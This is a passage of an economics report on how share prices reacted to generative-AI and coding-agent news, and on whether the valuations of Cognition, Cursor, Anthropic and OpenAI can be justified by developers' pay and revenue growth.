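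A second rise came, however, when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Schubert showed it in a talk transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), and added that investors come to expect such releases, so prices already reflect them. That makes later event studies harder to interpret.

Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, studied how shares in US information-technology firms with active GitHub projects reacted when GitHub opened Copilot to everyone on 21 June 2022, a year after previewing it. Ye scored each firm by the programming languages its developers used, because language models were trained on more code in some languages, such as Python, than in others. The shares reacted little on launch day.

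Over the next 10 to 30 days, exposed firms that spent relatively little on research and had long-serving developers did better than other exposed firms. Ye argues that experienced developers use AI to write more code, while beginners move to more creative projects because code that a machine could have written no longer proves their skill. A firm that mainly needs code written therefore gains most if its developers are experienced. Consistent with this, Ye's data on developers' activity show that the rise in coding after the launch came mostly from those with more experience.

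The share-price result is much less secure than the coding result. A 30-day window captures many price movements unrelated to the launch, and the launch was largely expected. Ye's comparison also depends on a small group of firms in one industry, those in the top quarter for exposure that also have the right mix of research spending and staff.

### News in 2026

The consulting firm Prometeia has run the same kind of test on the whole S&P 500 for several years of news about generative AI, with results reported in FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk*. For events from 2022 to early 2025, software and IT firms did 0.37% better than expected in the window from five days before the news to ten days after. With 13 further events, from May 2025 to February 2026, the average became 0.75% worse than expected. Financial firms went from 0.32% better than expected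 to 0.33% worse.

This is the best evidence that investors changed their minds about what AI does to software firms, because the method and the group of companies stayed the same. If the 0.75% loss is an average over old and new events, the new events alone must have had a larger average loss. But each event's window is 16 trading days long, and Anthropic's office plug-ins and its COBOL post moved the market only 13 trading days apart. Their windows overlap, so a study that includes both counts some days twice.

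Software firms differ in how easy their products are to replace. *Generative AI Product Displacement Risk* (Green, Li and Papanikolaou, 2026), as cited in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), found that firms whose products are easier to deliver digitally did worse around the launch of the plug-ins. Unlike workforce exposure, this measure is based on what a firm sells. The result fits the losses at legal publishers and data firms.

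The plug-ins also show how much a study's result can depend on the date a researcher picks. Anthropic launched them on a Friday, and shares slumped the following Tuesday, as CNN reported. A window of three trading days centred on the launch runs from Thursday to Monday and misses the slump. A window centred on Tuesday catches it, but picking Tuesday because shares fell that day biases the result towards finding a fall.

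The same difficulty affects the one study of the COBOL news. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, compared 31 firms in three groups:

- eight that look after old systems for others, including IBM, Accenture and Cognizant
- sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that probably run such systems
- seven large software and cloud firms, such as Microsoft and Salesforce, whose average return served as the market.

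Gong dated the event to 24 February, when reports of IBM's fall spread, although IBM had fallen the day before.

| Days counted around 24 February | Firms that service old systems | Banks, insurers and payment firms |
|---|---|---|
| That day and the next | −0.92% | +0.26% |
| One day before to one day after | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| Three days before to three days after | −7.63% | −4.80% |

Nearly all of the service firms' three-day loss fell on 23 February, the day of the post. Subtracting the first row from the second gives 5.47 points for that day. IBM's 13.2% fall accounts for at most 1.7 points of the eight-firm average, so the other seven must have lost an average of more than 4% beyond what software shares in general would predict. This is the clearest sign so far that investors expect coding agents to hurt companies that sell programmers' time.

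The result still comes from a single day, when new tariffs and a frightening essay about AI were both in the news. The standard error of 1.4 points is probably too small, because it is calculated as if the eight firms were independent, and shares of firms in the same business tend to move together. If their unexplained returns have a correlation of 0.3, the eight firms provide only as much evidence as about 2.6 independent ones (8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.3)).

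Gong also predicted that banks would benefit if replacing COBOL became cheap, but their shares fell too in the two longer windows. A score based on how often a firm's official filings mention terms such as "mainframe" didn't clearly predict the losses. Investors seem to have grouped firms by what they sell, without looking closely at how much old code each one depends on. Gong reasonably calls the study exploratory.

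### Following AI use week by week

Event studies need specific dates, but agents spread gradually, so another method measures how a firm's shares move with the amount of AI people use. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) did this in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They combined the weekly growth in users, spending and tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) into one measure. A firm whose shares tend to rise in weeks when AI use jumps has a high "AI beta".

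Between January 2024 and April 2026, shares in firms with the highest AI betas returned 0.6% a week more than shares in firms with the lowest. They also returned 1.7% more over the five days around releases of new models from the leading laboratories. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns reduces this five-day gap to 0.9%, which is only weakly distinguishable from zero. Releases by other developers had less effect. A gap of 0.34% a week remained when weeks with major releases were left out, so investors weren't reacting to launches alone.

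A gap of 0.6% a week compounds to about 37% a year, which is very unlikely to last. It may be a reward for holding shares that would fall if progress in AI stalled. Or investors may have repeatedly found that AI helped these firms more than they had expected, in which case the gap will close when the surprises stop. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski acknowledge that the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

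They also worked out which occupations the high-beta firms employ. Jobs with a lot of analytical work had lower AI betas, and jobs that involve dealing with people had higher ones. The usual rankings of which jobs AI can help with explained less than 2% of the variation. So studies may disagree about whether "exposed" firms gain or lose simply because they put different firms in that group.

### From share prices to job advertisements

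*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, published on 24 November 2026, uses this method to ask whether share prices predict hiring. The researchers measured only agents' share of AI use, counting responses that end with the model calling an outside tool, for instance to run code or edit a file. Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.3% in January 2025 to 76.8% in September 2026. About a third of the tokens in a sample from mid-2026 were used for coding.

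For each listed firm they then estimated an "agentic beta" from the previous 26 weeks, allowing for the general market:

$$r_{i,w} = \alpha_i + \beta_i F_w + \gamma_i r_{m,w} + \varepsilon_{i,w}$$

Here $r_{i,w}$ is the firm's return in week $w$ and $r_{m,w}$ is the market's, both in excess of the return on safe government debt. $F_w$ is that week's growth in agents' token use, and $\beta_i$ is the agentic beta. A high beta means that the shares tend to do well when agent use grows quickly. If anything, investors seem to expect such a firm to profit from agents rather than be harmed by them.

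The second half of the data is the text of 34.8 million US job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies and their subsidiaries, from January 2022 to July 2026. The researchers compared the average number of advertisements each firm posted per month over the next few months with its average over the previous three. They adjusted for industry, size, recent share performance, profits and several other differences.

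Firms with an agentic beta one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months, and 3.20% lower over nine months. The average firm in the study places about 2,000 advertisements in six months, so 2.11% is about 42 fewer. Exposure to AI use in general did not predict growth in advertisements once the comparison included exposure to agents.

Causation could also run the other way. If a firm quietly plans to hire less, investors may notice and push up its shares for that reason, at a time when agent use happens to be growing. To address this, Borri and colleagues used the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. They fixed each firm's beta three days before the release and tracked its job advertisements from then on. Firms with one standard deviation more exposure had 4.73% lower growth in advertisements over six months and 4.33% lower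 growth over nine. Firms with high and low betas had shown no clear difference in any month before the release.

The table shows the six-month effect by type of job. These estimates also account for general exposure to AI, which lowers the overall figure to 4.15%.

| Type of advertisement | Effect on this type | Effect on the firm's other advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Senior titles | −0.4% (could be zero) | −4.5% |
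| Asks for six or more years' experience | +1.5% (could be zero) | −4.9% |
| Junior titles | −5.0% | −3.7% |
| Expects the worker to use AI tools | −0.2% (could be zero) | −5.2% |
| Occupations where language models could help most | −3.4% | −4.6% |

The first two rows are consistent with the payroll evidence that older workers have escaped the decline. The third row qualifies that evidence, because the difference between junior jobs and all others is too small to be reliable. The firms seem to have spared senior staff and cut back on everyone else, including mid-level staff.

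The last row fits poorly with the idea that agents are taking over the work. If they were, advertisements should have fallen most in the jobs that language models can help with, and they didn't. They fell by 2.8% for production and transport workers, whose physical work a file-editing agent can't do, and by a similar 2.3% for the group of managers and professionals that includes programmers. The effect was close to zero among technology and telecoms firms, which employ many programmers, and largest in health care.

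One possible explanation is that firms that expect agents to save money hold back on hiring of every kind while they work out what they need. That would fit the evidence that hiring often falls before any work has disappeared. Another is that the beta may partly measure how well firms' shares recovered from the tariff scare. The 26 weeks used for the event began around the end of March 2025, just before President Trump's tariff announcement sent share prices plunging. Prices then recovered while agent use on OpenRouter grew almost sevenfold, from 0.22 trillion tokens in March to 1.51 trillion in May. A manufacturer whose shares recovered would therefore look like one that profits from agents, and it might well hire less afterwards because of the tariffs. The study adjusts for industry and past share performance, which should remove some of this effect, though probably not all.

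The researchers checked whether the beta is related to agents. Firms with higher betas were more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings over the next six months, by 1.4 percentage points on a base of 5.5%. The results also held when the researchers estimated the beta and counted advertisements in different ways. But exposure to agents that run on open-weight models, which anyone can download, predicted no change in hiring. The researchers take this to mean that the leading closed models matter most. It could also mean that 26 weekly observations from a service with 2% of the market are too little data to measure exposure reliably.

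Even if the effect is real, the agentic beta by itself explains about 1% of the variation in how fast firms' job advertisements grew after the release, which is too little to predict one company's hiring. Advertised pay didn't fall at the more exposed firms. The study also doesn't measure employment, and a firm that places 4% fewer advertisements may still be growing.

### What investors believe and what is true

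All these studies measure opinions that people have backed with money, so they are more informative than a survey. But share prices may not reflect what investors believe, and investors can be wrong.

The first problem is that people buy shares for reasons other than a forecast. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that part of the high price of AI shares comes from investors who want insurance against losing out if AI displaces them. They can't buy the non-traded stakes in AI that would gain most, so they bid up publicly traded AI shares as the next best protection.

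Suppose a share will be worth $150 if agents replace most programmers and $50 if they don't, and everyone thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. On average it is worth $100. A programmer might still pay $110, because the $150 would arrive just when their salary stopped. If the share traded at $110, an outsider who treated the price as a pure forecast would calculate a 60% chance that agents replace most programmers (50 + 0.6 × 100 = 110), although everyone believes the chance is 50%.

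Only later data can show whether investors are right, but there is some evidence that they know something. Schubert reported that firms with AI-exposed staff, whose shares gained in 2022, were more likely by the end of 2024 to advertise for people with generative-AI skills. They had also cut back on hiring for their most exposed roles, mainly where AI could do the core of the job. The agentic betas also predicted firms' later job advertisements. In these cases investors' opinions preceded the firms' behaviour, though a firm may also act on the same widely shared forecast as its investors.

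An event study of 23 February 2026 would place CrowdStrike among the firms that AI hurts, but AI-assisted attacks later raised demand for its products.

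## What do the valuations of the companies selling coding agents assume?

For Cognition to justify its latest valuation, roughly two million engineers would have to use its agents heavily, but none of them would have to lose their jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI are valued so much higher that the combined pay of every software developer in the United States wouldn't cover the yearly revenue the two companies need. Their valuations depend on selling AI for many kinds of work besides programming.

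### Four prices

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. On 3 December 2026 Cognition announced that investors had put in over $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion. They bought about 4% of the company, and the valuation applies the price they paid to the other 96%. The shares don't trade on an exchange, so anyone who thinks $78 billion is too much can only decline to invest. Investors in such rounds often get their money back first if the company is later sold at a low price, which makes their shares worth more than the staff's.

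Anthropic was in the same position in the spring, when it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Fortune, 2026). On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each for its stock market listing (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It was the biggest share offering ever (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The shares began trading the next day, so buyers and sellers now set the price, and it can change daily. In late October, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gave an expected valuation of $1.8 to $2.0 trillion, but two weeks later the target was $1.4 trillion. Changes in the business can't explain a drop of at least $400 billion in two weeks.

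SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion. It announced the purchase in June, days after its own share offering (TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, 2026), and completed it in August. SpaceX may have been paying for more than future profits, since Elon Musk has said that its Grok models improved after training on a lot of Cursor's data. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is an asking price, because the company was still raising money in November. It has put off any public listing until 2027 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

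| Seller | Price | Who set it, and when | Latest yearly revenue pace | Price ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | $78 billion | Funding round, December 2026 | Over $1.4 billion | About 56 |
| Cursor | $60 billion | Buyer of the whole company, completed August 2026 | Over $4 billion | About 15 |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | Public share offering, November 2026 | $67 billion | About 22 |
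| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Sought in a funding round, November 2026 | About $50 billion | 25 |

Anthropic's revenue here is its third-quarter figure times four. Cursor's comes from 投中网's *4个00后，估值4000亿* (2026), a Chinese account of the sale. It is hard to update because SpaceX now counts Cursor's sales in its AI revenue, which reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter and also includes rent from other companies for its computers (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

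### How much revenue a price needs

Today's price $V$ makes sense if the company will eventually earn enough to give its investors the return they want. Say they want a return of $r$ a year for $n$ years. By then the company keeps a share $m$ of its revenue as profit, and its shares sell for $k$ times yearly profit. The yearly revenue it needs at that point is

$$R = \frac{V(1+r)^n}{m\,k}$$

Suppose investors in Cognition want a return of 10% a year for five years, and that in 2031 it is a mature company with a 25% profit margin, valued at 25 times its yearly profit. Its $78 billion valuation would have to grow to 78 × 1.1⁵, or about $126 billion. That would require about $5 billion in yearly profit on about $20 billion in revenue, so its revenue would have to grow roughly 14-fold, or 70% a year.

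Bessen counted 2.5 million software developers in the United States. Assuming they earn $150,000 on average, their pay totals $375 billion a year. The same assumptions apply to all four sellers in the table.

| Seller | Yearly revenue needed in five years | As a share of US developers' pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | $15 billion | 4% |
| Cognition | $20 billion | 5% |
| OpenAI | $322 billion | 86% |
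| Anthropic | $387 billion | 103% |

The assumed 25% margin is probably optimistic for the sellers. Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, even before counting the cost of the shares it gives its staff. At a 10% margin, Cognition would need $50 billion of yearly revenue and Anthropic about $966 billion.

### Helping engineers or replacing them

Companies selling coding agents earn money from engineers who keep their jobs and use an agent. The customer-support software company whose pull requests doubled was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code by April 2026, or about $10,300 a year. At that price, Cognition would need about two million paying engineers to justify its valuation. That would be nearly four-fifths of American developers, though Cognition also sells abroad, to companies such as Mercedes-Benz.

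Whether employers would keep paying $10,300 a year per engineer depends on how much more work agents help them complete. Chen and Stratton's data ruled out a rise of more than 12% in completed work after firms adopted agents. For an engineer on $150,000, a 12% rise is worth up to $18,000 a year, so the agents would be worth their price. If the true gain is 5%, the extra work is worth $7,500 and the employer loses money. Those data end in March, and agents have improved since.

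An agent that replaced the engineer would save the whole $150,000, but the seller would get only part of it. If Cognition could charge a third, or $50,000, it would need to replace about 400,000 engineers to bring in $20 billion. If competition pushed the price down to a tenth, or $15,000, it would need to replace 1.3 million, and each replaced engineer would bring in only a little more than one who stayed and used the tool. Competition is already strong, and OpenAI is cutting its prices aggressively. So replacing engineers isn't obviously the better business, and Cognition's valuation doesn't depend on it.

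The result is different for Anthropic, though it is hard to say how much of its revenue comes from coding. According to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Claude Code's revenue passed an annual rate of $2.5 billion in February. Anthropic put its total annual rate at $14 billion that month, so Claude Code made up about 18% of it. Coding's share was larger, because firms such as Cursor and Cognition also pay for Anthropic's models. If coding is half of the $387 billion, reaching that amount would take 19 million engineers at $10,300 each, or replacing 3.9 million engineers at $50,000 each. The United States has only 2.5 million software developers. The rest of the world has many more, but most of them earn less.

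If much better agents raised finished work by 50%, the gain would be worth $75,000 per engineer, or about $190 billion across the United States. Anthropic would still have to collect nearly all of it, leaving almost nothing for customers or rivals. On these assumptions, the four sellers together need almost $750 billion a year in revenue, about twice what American developers earn, though some of that is counted twice because Cursor and Cognition pay part of their revenue to the model makers.

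Anthropic's investors are therefore relying heavily on agents doing for lawyers, accountants and other office workers what they have started to do for programmers. Agents do best where a program can check the result, which is less often possible in those jobs.

### How solid the revenue is

Most of these revenue figures are run rates, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. This works well for subscriptions but less well for customers who pay by use. For example, the bank that had Devin move hundreds of thousands of files off an old system presumably paid a lot while the work lasted, but it won't pay for that work again.

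OpenAI's figures show how imprecise a run rate can be. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, a pace of $40 billion a year, but its run rate at the end of that quarter was about $50 billion. The run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and the fourth quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that an earlier figure was about $70 billion and that part of the drop came from different accounting. The article is thinly sourced, but a $20 billion revision would change a valuation of 25 times run rate by $500 billion.

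Computing costs take a large share of what customers pay. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. That is 48 cents per dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the last quarter of 2025. Its adjusted operating margin rose from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It then fell to 11% in the third, on revenue of $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

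Anthropic has also promised to buy computing for years ahead. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts, while Mowshowitz puts the total nearer $800 billion. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of Tully's total, or about $441 billion, which equals more than six years of sales at the third-quarter pace. Many of its customers pay by use with no multi-year commitment, and the five largest bring in about a quarter of its revenue, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. If customers cut back, Anthropic still has to pay for the contracts it can't cancel. Some firms have already reduced their use of Claude Code because of what it costs (Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*), and in June Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described companies looking for cheaper models.

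Customers also switch easily, because an agent works on the customer's own code and a team can point a different one at the same files. By February Claude Code was earning about $500 million a year more than Cursor, and developers were posting online that they had cancelled one for the other. By autumn Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic in practical quality. Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% over the quarter, which is still fast, but its valuation assumes that it keeps the customers it wins.

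### Buying from a competitor

Cursor's history is the best argument against paying a high price for a company that depends on another company's model. In Cursor's early days, it supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee quoted in 鲍's Chinese history of the company, *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. Anthropic's executives privately told Cursor's managers that Claude Code was mostly a research project, but it became Cursor's main rival. Cursor also had reason to worry because Anthropic had cut off another code editor, Windsurf, during Windsurf's takeover talks.

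Cursor's gross margin was negative for a long time, so serving customers cost more than they paid. In January its chief executive told staff at an emergency meeting that they had to build their own model. They built it from Kimi, an openly available Chinese model, and it was cheap, fast and popular with developers. The new model improved the margin, but 钛媒体's *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* argues that Cursor never escaped the model makers' control, and it ended up belonging to one of them.

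Cognition also buys models from Anthropic and doesn't publish its margins. It recently made Devin's sessions up to 40% more cost-efficient, which could widen its margin or let it match cheaper rivals' prices. A 25% margin is a guess for any of these companies, and it is least certain for those that resell other firms' models.

Anthropic also depends on companies that compete with it. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in it and rent it computers. It now expects to pay SpaceX, which owns Cursor, up to $3.1 billion a month for computing.

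### Why investors pay anyway

Both companies are growing very fast. Cognition's revenue run rate rose from $492 million in May to almost $900 million in September and over $1.4 billion in December. If it kept growing at the pace of the last three months, it would reach $20 billion in about a year and a half, much sooner than the five years in the calculation. Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, meaning that existing customers spend 40% more than they did a year before.

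The sellers also have a lot of room to grow. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but those payments made up less than 0.1% of the companies' expenses in the third quarter. The analyst Ben Bajarin, whom Fried quotes, compares the sellers' revenue with the almost $1.5 trillion that businesses outside China spend on software each year. If some of that spending goes to agents, the sellers can grow without taking money from salaries, though software firms would have good reason to worry about their share prices.

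Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) argues that the world wants far more software than engineers have time to build, and that engineers will direct groups of agents like architects. It makes no case that agents will replace them. This is Bessen's argument about demand, and a seller has reason to prefer it. The effect on jobs is less clear in its best customer example. Cognition now credits Devin with Citigroup's 30% saving on technology vendors, and some of that money used to pay other firms' programmers. Cognition calls the saving a return of more than 20 times the cost. If a customer really gets back $20 for each dollar, Cognition could charge much more, unless the savings have other causes or rivals would undercut it, and probably both are true.

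Dina (2026), in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple*, points out that Cognition's price was about 53 times its revenue in both May and September. The price rose only as fast as sales, which is some evidence against a bubble in its shares. But justifying a multiple of 53 on revenue of $492 million requires far fewer customers than justifying a multiple of 56 on $1.4 billion. Companies usually find it harder to grow as they get bigger, and their multiples fall, but investors have so far assumed that Cognition will be an exception.
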